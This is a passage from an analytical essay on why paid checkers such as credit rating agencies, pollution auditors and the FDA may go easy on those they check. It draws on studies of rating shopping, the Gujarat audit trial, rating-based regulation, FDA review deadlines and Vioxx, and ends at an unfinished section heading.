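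Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite. Tranches rated by only one agency, S&P in particular, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggested that issuers had shopped for ratings. But they studied the securities inside CDOs instead of the CDOs' own tranches, and their data end before many of the downgrades. The later study's comparison is also fragile, because only 11% of its deals had a single rating, and those deals may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded.

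The pattern may have changed after the crisis. Owlett (2016), in a student thesis that repeats the test on newer CDOs, found that deals with two ratings had fewer downgrades than deals with one. He also found many more deals with a single rating and fewer disagreements between the agencies. He infers that issuers had moved their shopping into informal conversations before any formal request for a rating. A rule requiring disclosure of formal requests would not cover those conversations.

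### What competition does to standards

Competition normally improves a product because the buyer wants it to be good, but an issuer buying a rating may want it to be generous. Becker and Milbourn (2011), as summarised by Griffin and colleagues, found that serious competition from Fitch lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's company bond ratings by inflating them. They found no support for ratings shopping as the explanation. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that DBRS, a newer agency, gave more optimistic ratings before US regulators officially recognised them.

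Exhaust tests for cars pose the same problem on a smaller scale. In New York State, private garages test the emissions of cars whose owners can go to another garage next time. Bennett and colleagues, in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A garage that passes a dirty car harms people who breathe the air but are not its customers. Competitors were not assigned to garages at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, but the loss of customers whose cars failed shows how competition could push garages to pass more cars.

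A competitor can also raise standards if the checked party is not its customer. According to Griffin and colleagues, Xia (2012) found that competition from Egan-Jones, a small rating agency paid by investors, improved S&P's ratings of company bonds, especially those of firms that outsiders find hard to assess. A plausible reason is that a generous rating is easier to notice beside a sceptical one from an agency that has no issuers to please. In the honesty condition, such a competitor raises *p*, the chance of detection, whereas a third agency seeking the same issuers' business raises *g*, the gain from leniency. The number of checkers in a market is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the checking unless one also knows whose business they are competing for.

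### Taking the choice away in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the checked party can no longer choose its checker comes from industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

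The court had tried to prevent abuse. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and could close a polluting factory or cut off its electricity. But regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories that disclosed what they paid gave an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

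Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and placed about half of them at random in a reformed scheme. The others continued to hire their own auditors. The scheme made four changes:

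- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checkers measured the same pollutants in the same places, and they never audited plants of this class themselves.
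- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that average pay stayed at 45,000.

To see how the old system performed, the researchers also back-checked a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. The auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a report of very low pollution might have looked suspicious.

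Auditors in the reformed scheme reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, equal to half or more of the gap under the old system. They were 23 percentage points less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firms reported more honestly when the factory was not their client, so the effect did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

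Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. In a separate survey of the plants about six months after the last audit visits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues presume that these plants cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

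### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from each change, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once. A trial that assigned auditors at random but left out the back-checks might have found a much smaller effect, or none. The researchers have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own in the second year, but that evidence does not come from the random assignment of plants.

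They argue that the parts need one another, and the honesty condition shows why. Random assignment and central payment reduce *g*, because a lenient report no longer brings the auditor more work from that factory, though the factory could still offer a bribe. Back-checks increase *p*, so an auditor would want a larger bribe before risking a false report. But back-checks alone would do little if factories still hired their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still have reason to skip it.

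Assigning auditors could also create a new danger, because a factory that cannot change its auditor cannot escape one who demands money for a clean report. The scheme limited this by fixing the price of audits, and a back-check would also have revealed a false bad report.

Higher pay alone probably did not make the auditors honest. A well-paid auditor has more to lose if the regulator strikes him off, so a higher fee could in principle increase *V*. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit than the old practice, while average pay rose by only 21,000, so for the typical auditor the extra money mostly paid for the visits and laboratory tests. The higher fee made an honest audit affordable but nearly doubled its price, and money raised for the study covered the bill.

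The trial has other limits. It lasted two years, and the auditors knew the arrangement was temporary. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day of the audit. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

### Whether assignment would fix credit ratings

Some critics of the rating agencies want a similar system for bonds, in which a random draw, not the issuer, selects the agency. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, objects that an agency with no reason to inflate its ratings may still be bad at rating. He points to the period after the end of 2007, when banks issued almost no subprime mortgage bonds, compared with $509 billion in 2006. S&P therefore had almost no new subprime deals to win by keeping its old ratings high.

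In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS forecast that 292 of the 400 bonds behind the main subprime price indices would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. Three months later, the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all of them did. Lucas cites this research under his own name, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the outcomes support the forecasts. He concludes that only a lack of skill can explain S&P's ratings. Financial rules had created demand for high ratings regardless of their quality, and the agency had lost its skill at judging credit after decades of not needing it.

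The ratings were plainly too high, but "only" claims too much. An agency that downgrades a bond admits a mistake, and S&P may have wanted to avoid admitting too many at once. Griffin and Tang (2011) also found that S&P's surveillance team, which monitors deals after their sale, used less favourable assumptions than the team that rated new deals, which suggests that skill was not missing everywhere in the firm. Duflo and colleagues, who cite the same work, add that the surveillance team's judgements were more accurate. Lucas's evidence still shows that an agency can keep bad ratings in place for months after the reward for leniency has gone.

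The Gujarat auditors had no reason to be lenient, and they had a reason to be accurate because someone might repeat their measurement within days. Nobody can check a default forecast that way. A regulator could pay a second agency to rate a random sample of the same bonds, but this would show only whether the two agreed, and before 2008 agreement among the agencies was part of the problem. Checking ratings against actual defaults is slow, because a whole class of bonds may look safe until the first bad recession.

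Lucas would instead require the agencies to balance the fees they earn from issuers with income from selling credit research to investors, who would stop buying if it was poor. The agencies would again have customers who want accuracy. But Pagano and Volpin point out that investors who pay for ratings can pass them on to others, and the same is true of research. If enough investors do this, the agency cannot recover the cost of good research and has less reason to produce it.

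## When the law makes people rely on a rating

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy pointed out that credit rating agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s even though their ratings gave investors less and less information. Agencies often downgraded a borrower only after the bad news was public. Partnoy argued that they prospered anyway because the law obliged many investors to use ratings.

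### How ratings entered American rules

In 1930 the Federal Reserve Banks began using ratings to examine their member banks' bonds. A year later the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that a bank could value bonds rated BBB or higher at what it had paid for them, but had to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds.

In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying "speculative" securities. He referred them to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of the word, and in doubtful cases a bank needed the support of two manuals. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not qualify. Bankers in Missouri protested that the agencies' record did not justify relying on them for this judgement. The Comptroller replied in a speech that May that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments.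 But issuers, who until then had received ratings only after selling their bonds, now had reason to get them beforehand.

These early rules did not name any agencies, so a new agency could still hope to compete. That changed with the new capital rules for securities dealers that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975. These let dealers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The SEC had to stop dealers from using a sham agency that sold AAA ratings to anyone who paid, so it accepted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. Moody's, S&P and Fitch qualified at once, and at the end of 2000 they were the only NRSROs. *Regulating the Rating Agencies* (2004) argues that would-be competitors were probably the most clearly hurt by this regime.

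Other regulators also used the NRSRO category in their rules. Banks needed about five times as much capital for a BBB+ security as for an AAA one. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) notes that thrifts, a type of savings bank, could not own bonds rated below investment grade. Under a 1984 statute, a mortgage-backed security needed one of the top two grades from at least one NRSRO to count as a "mortgage related security".

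Insurers' capital requirements come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. It sorts bonds into six classes by rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, gives the charges for company bonds:

| NAIC class | Ratings | Capital an insurer must hold per $100 of bonds |
|---|---|---|
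| 1 | AAA to A- | $0.40 |
| 2 | BBB+ to BBB- | $1.30 |
| 3 | BB+ to BB- | $4.60 |
| 4 | B+ to B- | $10 |
| 5 | CCC+ to CCC- | $23 |
| 6 | Below CCC- | $30 |

If an insurer holds $100 million of a company's bonds, a one-notch downgrade from BBB- to BB+ raises its required capital from $1.3 million to $4.6 million. Assuming, for illustration, that capital costs the insurer 10% a year, the higher rating saves it $330,000 a year, even if the insurer thinks the rating is wrong.

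Money-market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt, show how such a rule can affect a market. In 1991 the SEC capped their holdings of "second-tier" commercial paper (short-term company debt with a good rating but not the best) at 5% of their assets. Partnoy reports a study by the economists Crabbe and Post, which found that the funds' holdings of this paper fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million in December 1991. The extra interest that second-tier borrowers paid rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points between June 1990 and February 1991. The rule was not the only cause. Several companies had defaulted on commercial paper, a recession had begun, and holdings had already dropped to $13.8 billion in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the change in July. But the defaults do not easily explain why funds sold almost all of what was left.

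### Selling permission instead of information

Partnoy explains his theory with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that grades meat. Shoppers pay for its grades, directly or through the butcher, only while the grades are accurate. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only Grade A meat, and only approved companies may grade it. Upton can now give a Grade A to meat full of fat and filler, and sellers will still pay for the grade. A stricter newcomer cannot take Upton's customers unless the department approves it. Upton still has to protect its reputation, but mainly with the department.

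Partnoy calls the approval that an agency sells under such rules a *regulatory licence*. In *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* (2009), given to the SEC after the crash, he compared it to a driver's licence, a permit to take part in a regulated activity. Investors would pay for poor ratings, he said, because the rules gave them no choice. An SEC rule also exempted NRSROs from the liability that other experts can face when their misleading opinions appear in the documents for a bond sale.

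Some people in the industry agreed with him. In a 1995 speech to the SEC's training institute for foreign regulators, Tom McGuire of Moody's called the regulatory use of ratings a "chronic sickness" in his business. He described agencies that lowered their standards so that insurers could buy junk bonds without the heavy capital charge. The agency, the bank, the issuer and the insurer all gained, and the agency lost no credibility because "there is no one to be misled". McGuire's account is more believable because Moody's profited from the system he was criticising, although Moody's may have expected to beat its rivals in an open market.

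Partnoy's historical evidence is suggestive. Ratings became more important in the 1930s and again after the mid-1970s, when regulators were adding rules that relied on them, and not in the quiet decades between. But both waves of rules followed financial crises, which would have made investors more interested in credit risk anyway. Partnoy also points out that European companies, which had fewer such rules, often did without ratings. S&P rated only 35 British companies in 1989. But European companies also borrowed more from banks and less from bondholders, so they had less use for ratings. He also suggests that issuers began paying for ratings because of the new rules, but Moody's and S&P had switched to charging issuers before the SEC's rule took effect.

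His remedy was to take ratings out of the rules. Congress ordered federal agencies to do this in 2010, but *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) argues that regulators thwarted the order.

### When careful rating stops paying

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) models how valuable a licence must be before an agency stops doing its job, which Partnoy did not calculate. The model assumes that investors are rational and know how the agency behaves. The economists considered this more realistic than assuming that buyers were trusting, because the institutions that bought mortgage securities often created them too.

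In a simplified version with invented figures, an agency can rate 100 bonds, 50 good and 50 bad. Selling a good bond creates $3 million of value, and selling a bad one destroys $2 million. Checking whether a bond is good costs the agency $0.5 million. An AAA rating also saves the buyer b million dollars in regulatory costs, and the agency can collect all of these gains as fees.

If the agency checks every bond and gives AAA only to the good ones, it earns

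50 × (3 + b) − 100 × 0.5 = 100 + 50b

If it checks nothing and gives every bond AAA, buyers know that half are bad and pay for an average one, which creates $0.5 million of value. The agency then earns

100 × (0.5 + b) = 50 + 100b

Once b exceeds $1 million, the agency earns more by rating every bond AAA than by checking them. If the bonds are complicated and each costs $0.8 million to check, the threshold falls to $0.4 million. Harris and colleagues likewise find that agencies are more likely to stop checking complex securities.

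Below the threshold, a rule that favours AAA bonds can make an agency check more or less carefully. It checks less carefully when most issuers are bad and a few are exceptionally good. Harris and colleagues infer that the arrival of subprime mortgages would have reduced checking. In the published version, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) add that such a rule always increases the volume of highly rated securities.

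By Harris and colleagues' figures, about 60% of CDOs were rated AAA, compared with 1% of company bonds. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because banks could design CDOs to earn AAA ratings. Even honest agencies would have given AAA ratings to a far larger share of CDOs than of company bonds.

If nobody in this market is fooled, people outside it bear the cost. Capital rules protect depositors, policyholders and, when a rescue is needed, taxpayers. According to a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, inflated ratings undermine rules meant to limit institutions' risk-taking, and low-quality ratings can cause disastrous losses for the institutions' clients.

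### Whether making investors pay would help

If ratings are inflated mainly because issuers pay for them, as Lynch and many other critics argue, an agency that investors pay should have no reason to inflate them. But if the licence matters too, investors may also want inflated ratings.

Fazeli tested this on Egan-Jones, the small investor-paid agency whose competition seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Insurers are among the biggest buyers of American corporate bonds. Every bond in an NAIC class carries the same capital charge, so an insurer looking for income has reason to buy the highest-yielding bonds in the class, which are often the riskiest. A higher rating on such a bond may also move it to a class with a lower capital charge. An agency that gives its subscribers these ratings has no conflict with them, but Fazeli says in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a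 later summary of the work on Oxford Law Blogs, that it has one with the regulator.

Fazeli used ratings from between the third quarters of 2013 and 2015. For each class and quarter, he ranked the bonds by how much more they yielded than US government debt. Among recently issued bonds in the top three classes, Egan-Jones tended to give better ratings to those with higher yields, after allowing for the issuer's size, debts and profits and the features of the bond. The odds that it would put a bond in a worse class were about a third as high for the highest-yielding 25% of bonds as for the lowest-yielding 25%. Moody's showed a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

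A direct test of the motive gave mixed results. If Egan-Jones wanted to save its clients capital, it should have been most generous to bonds just below a class with a lower capital charge. It was somewhat more generous just below class 1, although the evidence is weak. It was harsher just below investment grade, where one notch would save an insurer the most among these bonds. Fazeli later wrote that the results are stronger where a better rating could reduce capital charges, but the 2020 figures support that at only one of the two borders.

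The NAIC's rules also limit the effect of one agency's generous rating. A bond with two ratings goes into the class of the lower one, and a bond with three or more goes into the class of the second lowest. A third, generous rating therefore helps the insurer only when the first two fall in different classes. If Moody's and S&P both rate a bond in class 2, a class 1 rating from Egan-Jones leaves it there and saves the insurer nothing.

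Fazeli did not check whether the bonds that Egan-Jones favoured later defaulted more often, a check that Baghai and Becker did make for Indian agencies' consulting clients. Egan-Jones may simply have thought the market was too pessimistic about some borrowers. The study also covers only one agency over two years. It shows that payment by investors does not guarantee strict ratings, but not that Egan-Jones bent its ratings to please subscribers.

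Egan-Jones became an NRSRO in December 2007, so its ratings can be compared before and after it could sell regulatory licences. Beaver and colleagues (2006) compared it with Moody's while it was still uncertified, and Fazeli cites their study among those that led people to regard investor-paid agencies as more reliable. Bruno and colleagues (2016), as Fazeli summarises them, found that NRSRO status did not materially change the quality of its ratings. Egan-Jones still reacted faster than Moody's to changes in the economy and treated good and bad news more evenly.

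This is the best evidence here against a strong version of Partnoy's argument, since the agency gained a licence to sell and its work did not get noticeably worse. Fazeli objects that Bruno and colleagues measured quality mostly by speed and even-handedness. An agency could react quickly to news and still favour the high-yielding bonds its clients want to hold. A small agency that is still winning subscribers also has more reason to protect its reputation than Moody's or S&P, so the result may not apply to them.

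### What ratings still told investors

Defenders of ratings reply that investors used them because they were informative. Partnoy himself cites a study finding that about 10% of the bonds Moody's rated Aaa between 1900 and 1943 defaulted, compared with over 40% of those it rated Ba. Most of that period came before the 1936 ruling, so the study is weak evidence about ratings under the later rules. But AAA company bonds also had a near-zero default rate from 1970 to 2007, when the rules were spreading.

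Partnoy argues that the agencies kept such records clean by downgrading companies that were already failing. An agency that does this shortly before a company defaults can truthfully report that its AAA bonds almost never default. This would exaggerate how well ratings predict defaults, but it cannot explain the whole record. If the agencies had given AAA ratings to companies as freely as they did to CDOs, they would have had far more ratings to correct.

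Bond prices often move when an agency changes a rating, which suggests, but is not enough to show, that investors learn something from it. They may learn what the company's managers told the agency in private, or value the agency's skill at analysing public information. But a downgrade can also force institutions to sell the bond, or make it more expensive to hold, and the price would then fall even if nobody had learnt anything.

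Private contracts are better evidence for the defenders, because they show that people who had a choice still found ratings useful. Parties to swaps, for example, often agreed to post more collateral if their ratings fell, although no regulator required them to use ratings. Partnoy found it odd that they did not use market prices, which he thinks reflect credit risk sooner. One practical reason to use ratings is that they change less often than prices, so they lead to fewer disputes and sudden demands for cash.

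The licence argument is most convincing for complex securities, where checking was expensive and the capital savings were large. But company bonds brought their holders similar regulatory benefits, and their ratings proved much more reliable. The rules alone therefore cannot explain why mortgage ratings failed. Another cause must have contributed, such as how hard the securities were to assess or the fees from a few large banks.

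### A reputation that no longer depends on being right

The honesty condition, p × V > g, assumes that a checker loses its future business if someone catches it being lenient. A regulatory licence breaks that assumption, because some customers will stay whatever they think of the checker. V then has two parts: I, the business of customers who want information, and L, the business of customers who need permission. The first group leaves when leniency comes to light, but the second leaves only if the regulator withdraws its approval. If r is the chance that leniency leads to this, the condition becomes

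p × I + r × L > g

In the earlier example, an agency with $20 million of future business and a 10% chance of being caught had no reason to pass a bad product for $1 million. If $16 million of that business comes from customers who need an approved rating, only the other $4 million would leave if the agency were caught, so its expected loss from customers leaving is $0.4 million. It now has reason to stay honest only if r is above 3.75%.

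Better detection helps less here. Even if an inflated rating were certain to be discovered, the agency would lose only the $4 million that comes from customers who care about accuracy, unless the regulator also acted. Changing who pays for ratings does not restore the incentive to be accurate either, since investors who want a lower capital charge may be as happy with a generous rating as an issuer is.

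Accountability then depends on the regulator's willingness to withdraw its approval, and the rules made that harder. Only three agencies were NRSROs in 2000, so striking off Moody's or S&P would have disrupted the banks, insurers and funds whose capital requirements and permitted investments depended on its ratings.

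## Drug review funded by fees and run to deadlines

Only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new medicine for sale in the United States, so drug companies cannot shop for a lenient reviewer as bond issuers could. They do, however, pay the FDA *user fees* under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), which also led to the agency's review deadlines. Critics have blamed the fees and deadlines for dangerous drugs reaching patients, but the best-known failure of the period, the painkiller Vioxx, had more to do with the evidence the FDA received and its powers after approval.

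### The bargain of 1992

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, and 70% of new medicines reached patients in other countries first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives these figures in a letter supporting the fees, *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Patients with AIDS and other serious illnesses had campaigned for quicker access, and companies were losing sales while their patents ran down. Congress had set a limit of 180 days in 1962, but the FDA lacked the staff to meet it and faced no penalty for missing it.

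*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the 1992 law as a bargain in which the FDA got the staff it needed and companies and patients got quicker decisions. By 1997, the agency was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months of submission, and on 90% of priority applications, those for drugs that promise a significant advance, within six. In 1997 the standard goal became ten months, phased in by 2002. The staff of the FDA's drug review centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the fees.

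The FDA can meet its goal to act on an application by approving it or by sending the company a letter explaining why it cannot approve the drug yet. The company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the answer. In fiscal year 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. As the consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace, in *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, the fee "does not buy yes". Before 2008, by contrast, a rating agency usually earned its fee only if it published the rating.

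Industry fees have supplied about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs in recent years. That budget also covers generic medicines and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. By law, the fees must add to the money from Congress, not replace it, but fee income has grown faster, so the industry now funds most of this work.

### Negotiating with the companies under review

The fee program expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets the review goals for the next five years. Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) that legislators treat the bill as "must pass" because the FDA relies on the money.

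In the current round, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page listed 57 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer advocates and other stakeholders. The industry meetings were split among six specialist groups, so the count exaggerates the difference in influence. Still, industry helped draft the agreement. The FDA's minutes for March 2026 list negotiators from two trade associations, BIO and PhRMA, including employees of Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer. Another set of FDA minutes records the agency accepting a change that industry proposed to the draft letter. Consumer advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes and researchers' access to data at an FDA meeting on 20 April 2026, when the agency was already presenting the proposed agreement.

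The companies have good reason to take part, since they pay the fees and know where reviews get stuck. But an agency that must return to the industry every five years has a reason to keep it satisfied. Carpenter and colleagues say that the original law put the program's renewal at risk if the FDA missed its goals. Late reviews therefore threatened the agency's budget, which stands in for V in the honesty condition. Approving a dangerous drug on time helped the agency meet its goal, while a review that took three more months to find the danger counted as a miss. A safety scandal would also damage the FDA's standing, but perhaps only years later.

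### Approvals that pile up before the deadline

A review deadline matters most in the last few weeks before it, when reviewers can still meet it by finishing soon. Once a 12-month review enters its thirteenth month, speed no longer improves the FDA's record of meeting deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expected approvals to pile up just before the deadline and drop off just after it.

They tested this by estimating how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of review, counting only drugs still waiting at the start of that month. If 100 drugs are waiting and the FDA approves 30, the rate is 30%. If it approves 7 of the remaining 70 the next month, the rate is 10%. The rate accounts for the shrinking pool of waiting drugs, which would make a plain count of approvals fall even if reviewers behaved the same way every month. After the 1992 Act, the approval rate rose shortly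 before the deadlines, which supported the prediction.

Bunching alone does not show that reviews got worse. People often finish careful work on the day it is due. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, therefore looked at what happened to the drugs later. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times:

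| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If, for example, 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence interval is wide, from about 2.6% to 36%, because very few drugs are ever withdrawn. The third row is also the weakest evidence of harm, because a manufacturer may drop a tablet size that sells badly.

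### The FDA's reanalysis and the authors' reply

Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal later in 2008. They repeated the comparison using the agency's own records and did not find a significant excess of safety withdrawals or boxed warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data, reran the tests and reported that the link with later safety problems remained.

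The dispute was partly about which drugs belonged in which group. The FDA can extend a deadline when a company submits important new data late in the review, so a drug that seems to have missed its deadline may have met the extended one. With so few withdrawals, moving a few drugs between groups can change the result. The agency had the better records, but it was also defending its own performance.

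A second objection applies even if every date is right. The FDA presumably approves the easiest drugs early and takes longest over the difficult ones. Drugs approved near the deadline might then cause more trouble because they were harder to judge, not because reviewers hurried. Carpenter and colleagues answered this partly by comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved after it, which should be at least as difficult. But a drug approved late has often gone through a second round of review with more evidence, and the extra round may have made it safer. If so, more time does help, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from that of new data.

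In a 2012 follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and three co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their examination of records from the FDA's expert advisory committees also suggested that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review.

The best support comes from a separate research group, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), whose *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 later had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety announcement (KFF Health News, *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*). These events were about 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved close to a deadline. They were less frequent for drugs reviewed in under 200 days (Pharmacy Times, *FDA-Approved Drugs Need Continued Safety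 Monitoring*).

Downing and colleagues found that the shortest reviews had the best results, which counts against the idea that speed itself is dangerous. Reviewers may have rushed at the end of longer reviews, or easy drugs may have finished early. No regulator has assigned deadlines at random, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

### What faster approval was worth

Patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access under the user-fee laws gave consumers and producers combined benefits worth $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs later withdrawn. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the fee laws and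 assumed that nobody benefited from those drugs.

The study calculated the life-years saved by dividing dollar gains by $100,000 per year of life ($14 billion ÷ $100,000 = 140,000), not by measuring how long patients lived. It estimated those gains from the quantities people bought and the prices they paid. Buyers of a new drug rely on the FDA's judgement that it works and is safe, so its sales are a poor independent test of that judgement. Vioxx, for example, earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. The study makes a good case that faster review had large benefits, but its estimate of how far they exceeded the harms is less certain than it appears.

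Withdrawal rates are also somewhat reassuring. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that 3.10% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But withdrawals are too rare to reveal a modest decline in review quality, and a dangerous drug can stay on the market with a warning.

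### Fees without deadlines, and deadlines without fees

The benefits of faster approval do not show that the FDA needed both the fees and the deadlines of the 1992 bargain. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that review times fell as the FDA's staff grew, and that it made little difference whether the money for staff came from fees or from Congress. Extra reviewers can speed up a decision without leaving each reviewer less time to think. Fees that companies pay whatever the FDA decides are therefore a weaker threat to careful review than the fees that paid for credit ratings.

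Deadlines, unlike fees, determine when a reviewer has to stop examining an application. The 180-day limit of 1962 had little force without staff or a penalty, and the 1992 law supplied both. Congress could have paid for the extra staff itself and set either no deadline or a softer target, such as an average review time. With an average target, the FDA would still have benefited from finishing a difficult review in month 13 instead of month 15, so reviewers would have had less reason to rush in month 12.

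The fees did create one problem. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on sale for harm. The 2002 renewal allowed some spending on safety in a drug's first few years on the market, and in 2007 Congress removed the time limit. Until then, the FDA had to compete for money from Congress to monitor safety, while fees supported the reviews that companies wanted.

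### Vioxx and the missing evidence

Merck applied for approval of Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs, in November 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. A longer review of the same data would not have settled whether the drug caused heart attacks and clots. An FDA medical reviewer had written before approval that the available data could not answer that question and that only a larger set of patients would.

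A year later, the first large trial, Merck's VIGOR, gave about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had half as many serious stomach and gut problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, against 4 on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and Vioxx had not caused any. For that to explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 4/20). Aspirin, which doctors give for this purpose, prevents roughly a third. Chance could have widened the gap, since 4 is a very small number, but it would have had to widen it a lot for Merck's explanation to be right.

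The report of the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. The journal's editors complained in 2005 that at least two of the authors had known about the other three in time to correct the article. The authors replied that these heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Doctors reading the journal did not see the full count, but the FDA had it by the end of 2000.

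The FDA did not have all the evidence on Vioxx. Merck was also testing the drug in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents released in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials, which counted everyone who had started treatment, found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a count from the same trials that left out most deaths after patients had stopped taking their pills. It showed a smaller gap, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo.

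A better trial, APPROVe, ended the argument over Vioxx. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Over three years, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year. At those rates, a one-year trial with 500 patients in each group would produce about 7.5 events against 3.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after five years on the market.

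### What the FDA could do after approval

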